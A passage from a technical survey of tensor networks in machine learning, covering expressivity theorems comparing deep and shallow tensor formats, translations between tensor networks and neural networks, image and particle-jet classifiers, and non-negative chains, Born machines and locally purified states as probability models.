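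If each layer merges locations in pairs, there are log₂ N hidden layers, and the weight tensor is a tree tensor network, also called a hierarchical Tucker decomposition. If a single hidden layer multiplies all N locations together, the weight tensor is a canonical polyadic decomposition with one product term per channel. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for almost every deep network of this kind, a shallow network needs at least r^(N/2) channels to compute the same function, where r is the smaller of M and the number of channels in the deep network's first layer. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights. With 64 patches, four features per patch, four channels per layer and ten classes, the deep network has about 2,100 parameters, and the shallow one needs at least 4³², or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, channels.

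The proof puts the odd-numbered patches on one side of a cut and the even-numbered ones on the other. A shallow network with Z channels is a sum of Z product terms, each with rank 1 across any cut, so its rank is at most Z. The deep network first merges patch 1 with patch 2, patch 3 with patch 4, and so on. Each of these N/2 pairs straddles the cut, and the function computed from it generally has rank r. Multiplying functions of separate variables multiplies their ranks, so the deep network's rank reaches r^(N/2) unless the weights happen to cancel.

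Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets (2017), in *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks*, prove a matching result for chains. Their recurrent network corresponds to an MPS because it updates its hidden vector by multiplying it with the features of the next input, and applies no other nonlinearity after computing the features. The low-rank chains are the solutions of polynomial equations, so they either include every chain or have zero volume. A single chain with full rank rules out the first possibility and so proves that the exceptions have zero volume. For binary inputs, they use the chain that tests whether two strings are equal, with the bits of the two strings in alternating order.

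Trees and chains are much closer to each other than to the shallow format. Khrulkov and colleagues cite a theorem that any chain with bond dimensions up to r can be rewritten as a tree with bond dimensions up to r². A balanced tree with N leaves and bond dimensions up to r can also be rewritten as a chain with the leaves in the same order, because the first k leaves make up at most log₂ N complete branches. The chain's bond dimensions are then at most r^(log₂ N), which is 4,096 in the example with 64 patches and r = 4.

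In these theorems, a tensor network is a chain or tree that takes each input once, through a fixed set of features. The shallow model is also a tensor network, so the theorems compare tensor formats with each other. Cohen and colleagues show that a narrower shallow network cannot come arbitrarily close to a typical deep network, but the theorems don't determine how large the error would be. It could be small if most of the singular values across the cut are small.

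### Why ReLU networks behave differently

The proof relies on ranks multiplying, which they do under products but not under ReLUs. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, adapt the framework by replacing the product of two values a and b with max(a, b, 0), which is what a ReLU followed by max pooling computes. A shallow network still needs exponentially many channels to match some deep networks of this type, but one channel is enough to match others, whose weights form a set of positive volume.

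This is because a maximum discards the smaller value. If the values from the first patch exceed all the others, the output depends on that patch alone, and this stays true after small changes to the weights. Cohen and Shashua argue that such cases become rare as the number of channels grows, based on simulations with eight patches but no full proof.

With average pooling, the same architecture cannot represent every function, however wide it is. The output of the shallow version is a function of the odd patches plus a function of the even patches, so its rank across the split between odd and even patches is at most 2. Fully connected ReLU networks do not have this limit, which arises because each convolution covers only one patch. Cohen and Shashua extend the result to shallow networks whose windows cover somewhat less than half of the image.

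The size a shallow network needs to compute string equality depends heavily on its design. A shallow product network needs 2²⁰ channels. One with ReLUs and max pooling on single bits needs at least 26,215, by Cohen and Shashua's bound. The fully connected ReLU network above, which also has one hidden layer, needs three units. An exponential advantage of deep tensor networks over shallow ones is therefore not evidence of an advantage over ordinary neural networks.

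*Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) extends the link between chains and recurrent networks to recurrent networks that use rectifiers. But Borsoi and colleagues warn that results for architectures tied to a tensor format do not necessarily apply to more common architectures.

### Writing a tensor network as a neural network

A direct translation exists in one direction, from tensor networks to neural networks. *Neural tensor contractions and the expressive power of deep neural quantum states* (Sharir, Shashua and Carleo, 2021) proves that a neural network can imitate any tensor network whose individual values can be computed efficiently. The paper's setting is quantum physics, where the function to represent assigns a number to every configuration of N particles. The result covers a broader class of tensor networks than the depth theorems do. The networks can have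 any shape, including loops, as long as some order of contractions produces one output value in a feasible number of steps. Averages over all inputs do not have to be feasible to compute.

The neural network works with logarithms. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their logarithms, which any linear layer can do. Addition uses the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU:

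log(a + b) = log a + softplus(log b − log a)

For a = 6 and b = 2, this gives 1.79 + softplus(−1.10) = 1.79 + 0.29 = 2.08, which is log 8. The neural network can thus copy the contraction step by step, and the copy is exact when all numbers are non-negative. For negative or complex numbers, Sharir and colleagues add a fixed number of smooth operations that the network approximates.

The neural network needs about as many connections as the contraction has steps, plus a term that depends on the accuracy. For a chain with N variables, d features per variable and bond dimension χ, it needs on the order of N·d·χ² connections, about as many as the chain has entries, and a depth of about N. Multiplying neighbouring matrices in parallel reduces the depth to about log N but takes up to χ³ operations per variable.

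The theorem requires outputs that are never zero, because zero has no logarithm. String equality does output zeros, but one could replace them with a tiny positive number. The required model size depends so weakly on the smallest output that even 10^(−10¹⁰) makes no practical difference.

The translation preserves the function but obscures the easy way to compute its average. Sums cannot be moved through a softplus or a ReLU, so someone with only the translated network cannot use the distributive shortcut for chains and trees.

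Sharir and colleagues also prove that the reverse translation fails for chains and square grids. Their proof uses functions whose entanglement entropy across a cut is proportional to the number of variables on the smaller side. String equality with x before y is such a function, with 20 bits of entropy when each string has 20 variables. A chain with bond dimension χ can reach an entropy of at most log₂ χ, so χ must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In a grid of side L, only L bonds cross the middle while the entropy grows with L², so the bond dimension must be exponential in L. A convolutional network with L/2 blocks of layers can represent some of these functions. Sharir and colleagues leave open whether a tensor network of another shape could represent them and be efficient to evaluate.

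### Large bond dimensions with few free parameters

*On the descriptive power of Neural Networks as constrained Tensor Networks* (Collura, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network that corresponds to a chain with an enormous bond dimension is far more powerful than any chain that fits on a computer. It used restricted Boltzmann machines, which are shallow networks with N visible binary variables σⱼ = ±1 and M hidden ones. Summing over the hidden variables gives a product of one factor of bond dimension 1 and M factors of the form 2·cosh(b + Σⱼ Γⱼσⱼ).

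Each hyperbolic cosine is the sum of two exponentials, and each exponential is a product over the visible variables. Each cosine is therefore a chain with bond dimension 2, and the product of all M cosines is a chain with bond dimension 2^M. But the matrices in this chain are diagonal, and their entries depend on only N + M + N·M parameters. In an unrestricted chain of that size, every entry could be set independently.

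Collura and colleagues compared the models by using them to find the lowest energy of an Ising chain, a row of quantum spins that interact with their neighbours. The chain had 80 spins and was at the point where its correlations reach furthest. A Boltzmann machine with 160 hidden variables corresponds to a bond dimension of 2¹⁶⁰, although no function of 80 binary variables needs a bond dimension above 2⁴⁰.

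| Model | Bond dimension | Relative error of the energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 2¹⁶⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Boltzmann machine with links between neighbours | 8 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ordinary MPS | 8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The ordinary MPS was about fifty times as accurate as the restricted machine and ten times as accurate as the one with links between neighbours. Collura and colleagues then measured the longest chain of spins that each model could describe with a relative error of at most 10⁻⁵. This length grew with the bond dimension χ, roughly as χ^4.2 for the MPS and χ^1.9 for the machine with links between neighbours. Doubling χ therefore made the length about 18 times as great for the MPS, but less than 4 times as great for the machine. They report a similar advantage for tensor networks on a two-dimensional model of magnetism.

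Comparing the models at equal bond dimension favours the MPS, as Collura and colleagues acknowledge, because an MPS has more adjustable numbers than a linked machine with the same bond dimension. A linked machine with a single hidden layer has only three adjustable numbers. The power laws are also based on three bond dimensions for each model, and both physical systems have interactions only between neighbours, which suits tensor networks with the same layout.

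Collura and colleagues show that a large nominal bond dimension does not make a shallow network accurate on a function that a small chain describes well. This is compatible with the finding by Sharir and colleagues that deep neural networks can represent some functions efficiently that chains cannot. Training may also contribute to such differences. Medvidović and Robledo Moreno (2024), in *Neural-network quantum states for many-body physics*, consider optimisation the greatest challenge for neural networks in this field, whereas chains have established optimisation methods.

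### Changing what has to be cheap

The graph function from the beginning of this section needs a bond dimension of 2⁴⁰ in a chain. It can also be written as a network of small tensors with loops, and evaluating that network on one input only requires multiplying about 2,500 factors, one for each edge. Whether tensor networks can represent a function efficiently therefore depends on which calculations have to be efficient.

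Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Network Computations That Capture Strict Variationality, Volume Law Behavior*, use this observation to define a wider class of models, called "tensor network functions". These need only a fixed, efficient procedure that computes one output value from one input. This definition lets them turn any efficient feed-forward neural network into an efficient tensor network.

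A computer runs a neural network as a circuit of operations on bits, and the construction turns each logic gate in that circuit into a small tensor with two input indices and one output index. A copy tensor sends one bit to two places. A ReLU, for example, sets every bit of a negative number to zero, so the circuit copies the sign bit and combines each copy with one of the other bits. Contracting the tensors from the inputs to the outputs takes about as many steps as running the circuit. Liu and colleagues note that the resulting tensor network is not concise, because it represents every number in binary.

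This is compatible with the theorem of Levine and colleagues that a tensor network cannot copy an intermediate vector, because the circuit only needs copies of two particular vectors. When the input is a definite string of bits, every connection in the circuit carries either (1, 0) or (0, 1), which stand for the two values of a bit, and the copy tensor duplicates both correctly. It fails for a general vector (a, b), for which it produces a table with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas two true copies would give a², ab, ab and b².

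That condition fails for averages over inputs. The shortcut for chains replaces each input bit with the vector (½, ½), and the copy tensor then links the branches so that they no longer separate into independent bits. The contraction must handle all the circuit's loops at once. A general shortcut is unlikely to exist, because a small ReLU network can check whether 100 yes-or-no choices satisfy a list of constraints. Averaging the network's output over all inputs gives the number of solutions, and nobody knows an efficient way to count them in general.

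Liu and colleagues also apply their definition to square grids, where the usual approximation compresses the intermediate tensors by singular value decompositions. They make this compression part of the model, fixing where it occurs in the network but letting its values depend on the input. In a simulation of 14 quantum spins whose entropy grows rapidly, an ordinary MPS would need a bond dimension of 128 to represent the whole evolution exactly. A tensor network function compressed to dimension 2 already reproduced the entropy's growth in proportion to system size, and one compressed to dimension 8 matched the main features of the full evolution.

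This extra capacity also makes the model harder to analyze. Chains and trees are linear in the features of each variable, but this model is not, because its compression depends on the input. Its singular values describe the calculation for one input and do not provide a canonical form for the whole function.

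## Classifying images and particle-collision data

Stoudenmire and Schwab's digit classifier became the starting point for most attempts to train tensor networks on labelled examples. They tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

### Training a chain on handwritten digits

The chain follows a zigzag path through the 14×14 pixels, which keeps neighbouring pixels fairly close together. While a training sweep adjusts one merged pair of tensors, the other tensors stay fixed and reduce each image to a list of numbers. With a bond dimension of 120 and two features per pixel, this list has 120 × 2 × 2 × 120 = 57,600 entries. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights are the entries of the merged tensor.

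The target score is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, and training minimises the squared deviations from these targets. For each class, the gradient step changes the merged tensor in proportion to the sum, over all training images, of

(target − score) × (reduced image)

An image whose scores are already right has no effect. Each step on its own is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has no false minima, but this is not true of the chain as a whole.

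The error settled after two or three sweeps. With a maximum bond dimension of 10, Stoudenmire and Schwab found an error of about 5% on both the training and the test images, so the chain was too limited to fit even its training data. At 20 the test error was about 2%, and at 120 it was 0.97%, or 97 wrong answers out of 10,000. The training error at 120 was only 0.05%, so most of the remaining mistakes were on new images.

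Convolutional networks had by then brought the error on full-size digits below 0.3%. MNIST has since become too easy a test to distinguish between good models, and *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hsing and Tu, 2026) describes it as a basic sanity check. *Interaction Decompositions for Tensor Network Regression* (Convy and Whaley, 2022) made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of model the same digits, shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The tree tensor networks classified about 98.5% correctly, and Inception, a deep convolutional network, classified 99.09% correctly.

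### Bond dimension and capacity

A larger bond dimension lets a chain fit arbitrary labels on more inputs, which helps until the chain starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. Khavari and Rabusseau (2021), in *Lower and Upper Bounds on the Pseudo-Dimension of Tensor Network Models*, measure this capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. For a network of T tensors with N parameters, they prove that the VC dimension is at most 2N·log₂(12T).

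The proof treats the score of each input as a polynomial in the N parameters. The polynomial's degree is at most T, because each tensor enters the product once. By a theorem of Hugh Warren, n such polynomials can have at most (4eTn/N)^N combinations of signs. There are 2^n ways to sort n inputs into two groups, which exceeds Warren's limit when n is large enough, so some of the sortings are then impossible.

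A chain with 196 pixels and two features per pixel has about 392·χ² parameters, where χ is the bond dimension, so doubling χ quadruples the upper bound. That bound is about 880,000 for χ = 10 and 126 million for χ = 120. Khavari and Rabusseau's general lower bound for χ = 120 is only 28,800. They prove that the upper bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor, but only for chains whose bond dimension equals the number of features per input.

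These bounds are too loose to explain the results on MNIST. The companion bound on the gap between training and test error guarantees a gap below ten percentage points for a two-class chain with χ = 10 only if the chain is trained on roughly 560 million images. The ten-class chain was trained on 60,000 images and had almost no gap at χ = 10 and a gap of less than one point at χ = 120. Stoudenmire and Schwab were surprised that the model did so well on new images without any explicit penalty on its parameters. Khavari and Rabusseau suggest looking for bounds that depend on the data, as theorists have done for large neural networks.

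The number of features per pixel also affects capacity. In a toy problem with two inputs and 200 training points from two overlapping clusters, Stoudenmire and Schwab found a nearly optimal decision boundary with two features per input. With six, the boundary became highly irregular and followed the individual points.

### A natural classifier with too much entanglement

Chains work well in physics because entanglement there is low, and the same explanation would hold for images if the ideal weight tensor for digits also had low entanglement. Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*. For each digit, they summed the feature tensors of all its training images and used the result as a plausible candidate for the weight tensor that the chain learns.

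The resulting score measures how similar a new image is to the training images of that digit. For two pixels with grey values x and y, the inner product of their feature vectors is cos(π(x − y)/2), which is 1 if the pixels match and 0 if one is black and the other white. The similarity of two images is the product of these cosines over all pixels, and the new image's score is the sum of its similarities to those training images. Martyn and colleagues found that this classifier is reasonably accurate on both training and test images.

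They then cut the images of the digit 3 into a top and a bottom half. Each training image contributes one product term to the sum, so the rank across the cut is at most the number of images. Two images usually differ in several pixels in each half, which makes the terms nearly orthogonal and the singular values nearly equal. With 1,280 images, the rank needed for a good approximation was close to 1,280. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, so an accurate chain would need a bond dimension of about 6,000. Keeping only 120 of 6,000 nearly equal singular values would preserve about 2% of the squared weight.

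So the successful chain with bond dimension 120 must have learned something very different from this sum. This rules out one simple version of the physical explanation, in which training compresses a natural weight tensor that already has little entanglement. Other low-rank tensors can still classify the same images well. For example, if one pixel were black in every 3 and white in all other digits, a tensor of rank 1 could recognise the 3s perfectly, while the sum of training images would still have a rank in the thousands.

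In a second experiment, Martyn and colleagues removed all long-range bonds by dividing the full 28×28 images into square blocks and giving each block its own small tensor network, with no bonds between blocks. The score for a class is the product of the block scores, so on a log scale the model adds up separate evidence from each block.

| Block size | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
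| 1×1 | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| 2×2 | 99.97% | 94.7% |
| 3×3 | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| 4×4 | 99.98% | 95.4% |

Blocks of four pixels are therefore enough to fit the training images almost perfectly. Replacing the networks inside the blocks with short chains raised the best test accuracy to 96.2%, still well below the full chain's 99%. Martyn and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and hope that better training would close it. The experiment shows that long-range bonds are unnecessary for fitting the training set, but until someone closes the gap, it remains possible that they help classify new images.

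The images themselves have simpler correlations than the sum of their feature tensors. In *Interrogating the Tensor Network Regression Model*, Convy (2023) used neural networks to estimate how much information one part of an image carries about the rest. In MNIST and in Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs, this information grew with the length of the boundary between the two parts rather than their area, a pattern physicists call an area law. A square grid of tensors fits such data better than a chain because the number of bonds between two regions of a grid also grows with the length of their boundary.

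### Which products of pixels matter

A chain or tree built on the features 1 and x computes a weighted sum of products of pixel values, with one product for each subset of the pixels. Convy and Whaley call the number of pixels in a product its degree. An 8×8 image has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) products, too many to examine one by one. But the total contribution of each degree is well defined, because multiplying every pixel value by t multiplies the part of degree j by t^j. Convy and Whaley compute these contributions exactly by keeping the degrees separate during the contraction. The computation this takes can grow with the square of the number of pixels.

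They trained ten trees and ten rings (chains whose two ends are joined) with bond dimension 20, then added the contributions one degree at a time, starting from the lowest. On MNIST, accuracy kept rising until about degree 31 for the rings and 38 for the trees. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, it rose until degree 44 for the rings and 54 for the trees. Nearly every degree on its own did no better than guessing. In the Fashion-MNIST models, some contributions had magnitudes between 100 and 10,000 although the final scores had to lie near 0 or 1, so the high degrees largely cancelled each other.

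The task does not require such high degrees. When Convy and Whaley trained new models on low degrees only, a tree limited to degree 8 or less was about 0.1 percentage points more accurate on MNIST than the full tree, while using fewer than one in a billion of the products. On Fashion-MNIST, the same limit lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. However, cutting the fully trained MNIST models off at degree 4 reduced accuracy to 71% for the rings and 61% for the trees. Training had therefore produced a more complicated function than the data required, which became clear only when new models were trained on low degrees.

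The decomposition depends on which shade of grey is assigned the value zero, though not on the gauge. Convy and Whaley scaled pixels to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If they had used the range from 0 to 1, the product x₁x₂ would have become (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) = x₁x₂ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ¼, which has parts of degree 0, 1 and 2. The same classifier would then be divided differently among the degrees, although its highest degree would stay the same.

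A low degree does not imply a small bond dimension either. If the 64 pixels of an arbitrary quadratic function are split into two halves of 32, the products with one pixel from each half form a 32×32 table of coefficients, whose rank can be 32. The terms confined to one half can raise the rank by 2, so an exact representation can need a bond dimension of 34. For an arbitrary function of degree 4, the same kind of count gives 562. Convy derives general bounds of this type and concludes that a practical tensor network cannot represent most low-degree functions exactly.

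Even so, the restriction barely reduces accuracy on these images. Convy and Whaley compared their low-degree networks with regressions that set every coefficient up to degree 4 freely. The networks came very close to the regressions in accuracy, and higher-degree networks could do better with fewer parameters. A free regression of degree 4 on 64 pixels has 679,121 coefficients per class, so a low degree alone does not make a classifier short enough to read.

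### Identifying quarks in particle jets

Particle physics offers a test with few inputs, each with a physical meaning. When protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider, they can produce a b quark or its antiparticle, which then turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. In *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data*, Felser, Trenti and colleagues (2020) trained a tree tensor network and a deep neural network to tell which of the two started a jet, using about 700,000 simulated events from the LHCb experiment. There are 16 inputs. Fifteen are the charge, momentum relative to the jet and distance from the jet's axis of each of five particles (a muon, kaon, pion, electron and proton), and the last is the jet's total charge.

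Both models could leave a jet unclassified when their confidence was low. The tree classified 54.5% of the test jets and was right for 70.56% of these. The neural network, which had three hidden layers of 96 units, classified 55.3% and was right for 70.49%. Physicists combine the two numbers as (share classified) × (2 × accuracy − 1)², which gives about 0.092 for the tree and 0.093 for the neural network. Both values are roughly ten times that of the standard method, which uses the charge of a muon and so works only for jets that contain one. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.97, but the tree was more often extremely confident, especially when a muon was present.

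Felser and colleagues then used the trained tree to choose the most useful inputs. They calculated the entropy at the cut between each input and the rest of the tensor. If the entropy is zero, the weight tensor is a product of one part for that input and another for the rest, so the input multiplies the scores of both classes by the same factor. This factor cancels when the model converts the scores into probabilities, so removing the input doesn't change them.

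This rule requires one tensor for both classes, with the class index on the same side of the cut as the other inputs. Calculating the entropy for each class separately can give the wrong answer. In the model of Martyn and colleagues with 1×1 blocks, the weight tensor of every digit has zero entropy at every cut, yet the model correctly classifies 91% of the test digits by using the pixels together.

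The second measurement was the correlation between pairs of inputs in the learned tensor. If two inputs are perfectly correlated for both classes, one of them is redundant. Using both measurements, Felser and colleagues kept the three muon inputs, the three kaon inputs, the charge of the pion and the total charge. A new tree trained on these eight inputs was 62.8% accurate when it classified every jet, compared with 63.5% for all 16 inputs. A tree trained on the eight discarded inputs reached only about 52%, barely better than guessing. A slower, independent analysis of which particles matter was consistent with the selection.

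The retraining is important because the entropy of the weight tensor counts all combinations of inputs equally, including those that rarely or never occur. It could therefore give a high rank to an input that makes little difference on real jets. Here the ranking passed a direct test of its predictions, which most claims about the interpretability of tensor networks have not done. The ranking identifies useful inputs but does not explain how the model combines them. Researchers can also rank the inputs of a neural network, usually by changing or removing them and measuring the effect. The tree's advantage is that they can compute the ranking from its weights alone.

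Heavy truncation after training also had little effect on the tree's accuracy. Reducing its bond dimension from 200 to 10 cut the number of parameters from 51,501 to 1,311 and left the accuracy at 63.4% over all jets. At a bond dimension of 5, only 303 parameters remained and the accuracy was 62.0%. A prediction with this smaller tree took 37 microseconds instead of 345, or 19 with the eight selected inputs. The LHCb trigger, which selects the collisions to keep while the experiment is running, has to make a decision about every microsecond, so Felser and colleagues expect real-time use to require special hardware.

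### Clothing pictures and hybrid networks

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows ten types of clothing instead of digits, and it is considerably harder to classify. It is still a small test by current standards. Valverde and colleagues find that most evaluations of tensor-network classifiers use these two datasets and that few use large, modern ones.

A pure tensor-network classifier computes fixed features of each pixel and then only multiplies and adds. A hybrid applies other nonlinear functions between or after the tensors. Bilinear classifiers, which researchers have trained on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, are therefore not hybrids. The table shows results on Fashion-MNIST, mostly from the comparison by Hsing and Tu, who count the deep tree among the tensor networks. The fully connected baseline comes from *Tensor-based Multi-layer Decoupling* (2026) and the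 deep tree from *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (2025).

| Model | Kind | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | tensor network | 88.0% |
| Square grid | tensor network | 88.3% |
| Fully connected network | neural network | 89.1% |
| Tree with low-rank tensors | tensor network | 90.3% |
| Deep tree | tensor network | 92.4% |
| One convolutional layer | neural network | 92.5% |
| One tensor-augmented layer | hybrid | 93.1% |
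| VGG-16 | neural network | 93.5% |
| Two tensor-augmented layers | hybrid | 93.7% |
| GoogLeNet | neural network | 93.7% |

The best tensor networks score higher than a plain fully connected network and about the same as a convolutional network with one convolutional layer. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are deep convolutional networks from 2014, and Hsing and Tu note that newer designs trained on additional, altered copies of the images score higher. The grid scores only 0.3 points higher than the chain, although its layout fits the area law that Convy found in images. The gain may be small because grids are harder to train and require approximate contraction.

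The hybrid by Hsing and Tu changes what the kernels in a convolutional network compute. An ordinary kernel slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of the nine pixels in each 3×3 patch. Theirs computes the features x and 1 − x for each pixel, forms all 2⁹ = 512 products that take one feature from each pixel, and computes a weighted sum of these products. For a black-and-white patch, exactly one product equals 1 and the others are 0, so the kernel is a lookup table with one entry for every black-and-white patch. For grey patches, it interpolates between the entries.

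A person could print and inspect such a table for the first layer. The later steps are harder to analyse because they include nonlinear functions, which block the distributive shortcut. In models with two tensor layers, the first is followed by a sigmoid, a smooth function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output of the tensor layers then passes through an ordinary hidden layer of 128 neurons with an activation such as the ReLU. In models with one tensor layer, this hidden layer contains most of the parameters. Hsing and Tu describe the design as interpretable but do not test whether people can understand or predict it.

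The kernels also have no bonds, because each is a full tensor of 512 numbers, small enough to store without compression. The result is therefore evidence that products of neighbouring pixels are useful features, but it does not support the use of chains or trees. With one kernel, the tensor layer reached 89.7% accuracy. For tensor layers with up to 32 kernels, an ordinary layer needed two to four times as many kernels to match their accuracy. The accuracies are slightly optimistic, because Hsing and Tu took the best test result from each training run before averaging over five runs. They did the same for their own one-layer convolutional network, so this does not favour the hybrid over that network, but it matters for the narrow differences from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

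Researchers disagree about why pure tensor networks lag behind on images. Hsing and Tu argue that these models suit the long-range correlations of quantum systems, while local patterns dominate in images. Valverde and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle and blame immature software, unsuitable hardware and too little contact with applied machine learning.

Locality cannot be the whole explanation. The block models of Martyn and colleagues are purely local, and with 3×3 blocks they reached only 86.9% on Fashion-MNIST, while Hsing and Tu's hybrid reached 93.1% with a single layer of 3×3 tensor kernels. The hybrid applies the same kernels at every position, so learning to recognise a sleeve in one place helps it recognise sleeves elsewhere. Its patches also overlap, and its hidden layer can combine evidence from distant parts of the image. The block models have none of these features,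 and nobody has tested which of them account for the difference.

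## Modelling probability distributions and detecting anomalies

Unlike a classifier, which only has to score the inputs it receives, a probability model has to assign a probability to every possible input, and these probabilities must add up to one. Chain and tree tensor networks can compute the sum over all inputs efficiently, but most neural networks cannot.

### Three ways to keep probabilities non-negative

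A tensor network can output negative numbers, so it must be restricted before its output can serve as a probability. In *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*, Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019) compare three kinds of restricted tensor chain.

The small tensors in a non-negative chain have no negative entries. Dividing the chain's output for an input by Z, the sum of its outputs over all inputs, gives that input's probability. Such chains are equivalent to hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random from one step to the next and produces an observed symbol at each step. Each value of a bond index corresponds to one hidden state, and each tensor entry is the probability of moving to a state times the probability that this state produces the observed symbol.

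A Born machine allows negative or complex entries and squares the magnitude of the output before dividing by Z. It is named after the physicist Max Born, whose rule gives the probabilities of quantum measurements in the same way.

A locally purified state gives every small tensor an extra hidden index. It squares the output for each setting of the hidden indices and adds up the squares. If each hidden index has only one value, it is a Born machine. A locally purified state can also reproduce any non-negative chain without larger bonds. To do this, it replaces each entry with its square root and uses the hidden indices to record the bond values, so the terms stay separate until they are squared.

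The function f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ illustrates all three if its variables are bits. Its factors have no negative entries and its values add up to 4, so f/4 is a non-negative chain. It gives (1,1,1) a probability of ½, and (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) a probability of ¼ each. The Born machine f²/6 gives the same three inputs probabilities of ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. A locally purified state can use a hidden index to select one of the two terms of f. The sum of squares is then (x₁x₂)² + (x₂x₃)², which equals f because the variables are bits, so this model gives the same probabilities as the non-negative chain.

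### Exact answers on a chain of three variables

To find Z for the Born machine, one places two copies of the chain side by side and sums over each variable in turn. What passes along the chain is a table E with one row for each bond value of the first copy and one column for each bond value of the second. The factor [x₁, 1] is [0, 1] or [1, 1]. Multiplying each vector by itself and adding the two results gives

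E = [0 0; 0 1] + [1 1; 1 1] = [1 1; 1 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The middle factor is zero for x₂ = 0 and the identity for x₂ = 1, so E stays the same. The last factor is [1, 0] for x₃ = 0, which picks out the top left entry, 1. For x₃ = 1 it is [1, 1], which adds all four entries to give 5. Therefore Z = 1 + 5 = 6.

The same pass gives a marginal, which is the probability of some variables regardless of the others. Here x₃ is 1 with probability 5/6. To compute a conditional probability, one fixes the known variables and sums over the unknown ones. For example, if x₃ = 1, then x₁ is 1 with probability 4/5.

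Exact sampling repeats this step for each variable in turn. The first variable drawn is x₃, which is 1 with probability 5/6. If x₃ = 1, x₂ must also be 1, and x₁ is then 1 with probability 4/5. The product 5/6 × 1 × 4/5 is ⅔, the correct probability of (1,1,1). Each sample is independent of the previous ones.

For N variables with d values each, computing the normalising constant Z takes about N·d·χ² steps for a non-negative chain with bond dimension χ and about N·d·χ³ for a Born machine. A locally purified state takes the Born machine's number of steps multiplied by the number of values each hidden variable can have.

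*Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compares the chain with several neural generative models, which usually have some of these abilities but not all. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random numbers into an image but gives no explicit probability for it, and working back from an image to the random numbers is difficult. A restricted Boltzmann machine gives relative probabilities, but its normalising constant Z is infeasible to compute at realistic sizes. Drawing samples from it takes a long series of random changes, which can get stuck near one kind of image.

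Autoregressive models, which predict each variable from the ones before it, give exact probabilities and samples. But using them to fill in the beginning of an image from its end takes a lot of computation, because it requires the marginal probability of the end, which is a sum over all possible beginnings. Similarly, a classifier that predicts a label from the features cannot predict some of the features from the others (Peharz, 2026, *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*). A chain can make all these predictions with one set of tensors. Exact Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, depend on such marginals.

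### Which model needs the smallest bonds

Glasser and colleagues compare the bond dimensions that the three models need to represent the same distribution exactly. Let i and j be 20-bit whole numbers, and let a chain read all the bits of i, then all the bits of j.

| Probability proportional to | Non-negative chain | Born machine with real entries | Locally purified state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
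| i + j | 2 | more than 155,000 | 2 |
| (i − j)² | at least 20 | 2 | 2 |

A non-negative chain can represent i + j with two product terms, i·1 + 1·j. A Born machine must represent a square root of this sum, where each value can have either sign. Glasser and colleagues use a result about prime numbers to show that no choice of signs gives a low rank. The required bond dimension is at least about the number of primes below 2²¹ and grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

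The square root of (i − j)² is i − j, so a Born machine again needs only two terms. A non-negative chain cannot subtract, and its bond dimension must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits. Neither model is therefore better in general, and the gap between the bond dimensions they need has no upper limit in either direction.

Complex numbers can remove the difficulty with i + j at the cut between i and j, since |√i + √−1·√j|² = i + j. Glasser and colleagues construct distributions over 2N bits that a complex Born machine represents with a bond dimension of 2, while a real one needs at least N. They conjecture that the bond dimension of a complex Born machine can also exceed that of a non-negative chain by an unlimited factor, but they prove only that it is sometimes larger.

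They recommend locally purified states because these never need a larger bond dimension than a non-negative chain or a Born machine with the same type of numbers. This does not always mean fewer parameters, since the hidden indices enlarge every tensor. The theorems also concern exact representation only, and Glasser and colleagues leave open how much of the advantage remains when a small error is acceptable. (An ordinary chain whose output happens never to be negative can be smaller than all three, but there is no clear way to keep its output non-negative during training.)

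To test approximation directly, they generated 50 random distributions over two variables with 20 values each and another 50 over eight bits, then fitted each kind of model to them. Locally purified states and complex Born machines approximated these distributions more closely than non-negative chains and real Born machines did, at equal bond dimension and at equal numbers of parameters. On six small real data sets, including medical records and congressional votes, Born machines and locally purified states fitted the data clearly better than non-negative chains with the same bond dimension.

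Those six comparisons measured the fit to the training data. Glasser and colleagues tested the models on new data for one data set, which records people's family situation at each age from 15 to 30 in eight categories. They trained on 1,000 people, chose among the models with another 500, tested on a further 500, and repeated the procedure from 20 random starting points. Born machines and locally purified states again did better than non-negative chains and hidden Markov models, even with small bonds. This supports squaring but is weaker evidence for the extra hidden indices of locally purified states.

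Squaring makes the bonds harder to interpret. In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state has a probability given the observations. The bond values of a Born machine have no probabilities of their own, because they contribute positive and negative amounts that partly cancel before the squaring.

### Learning images without labels

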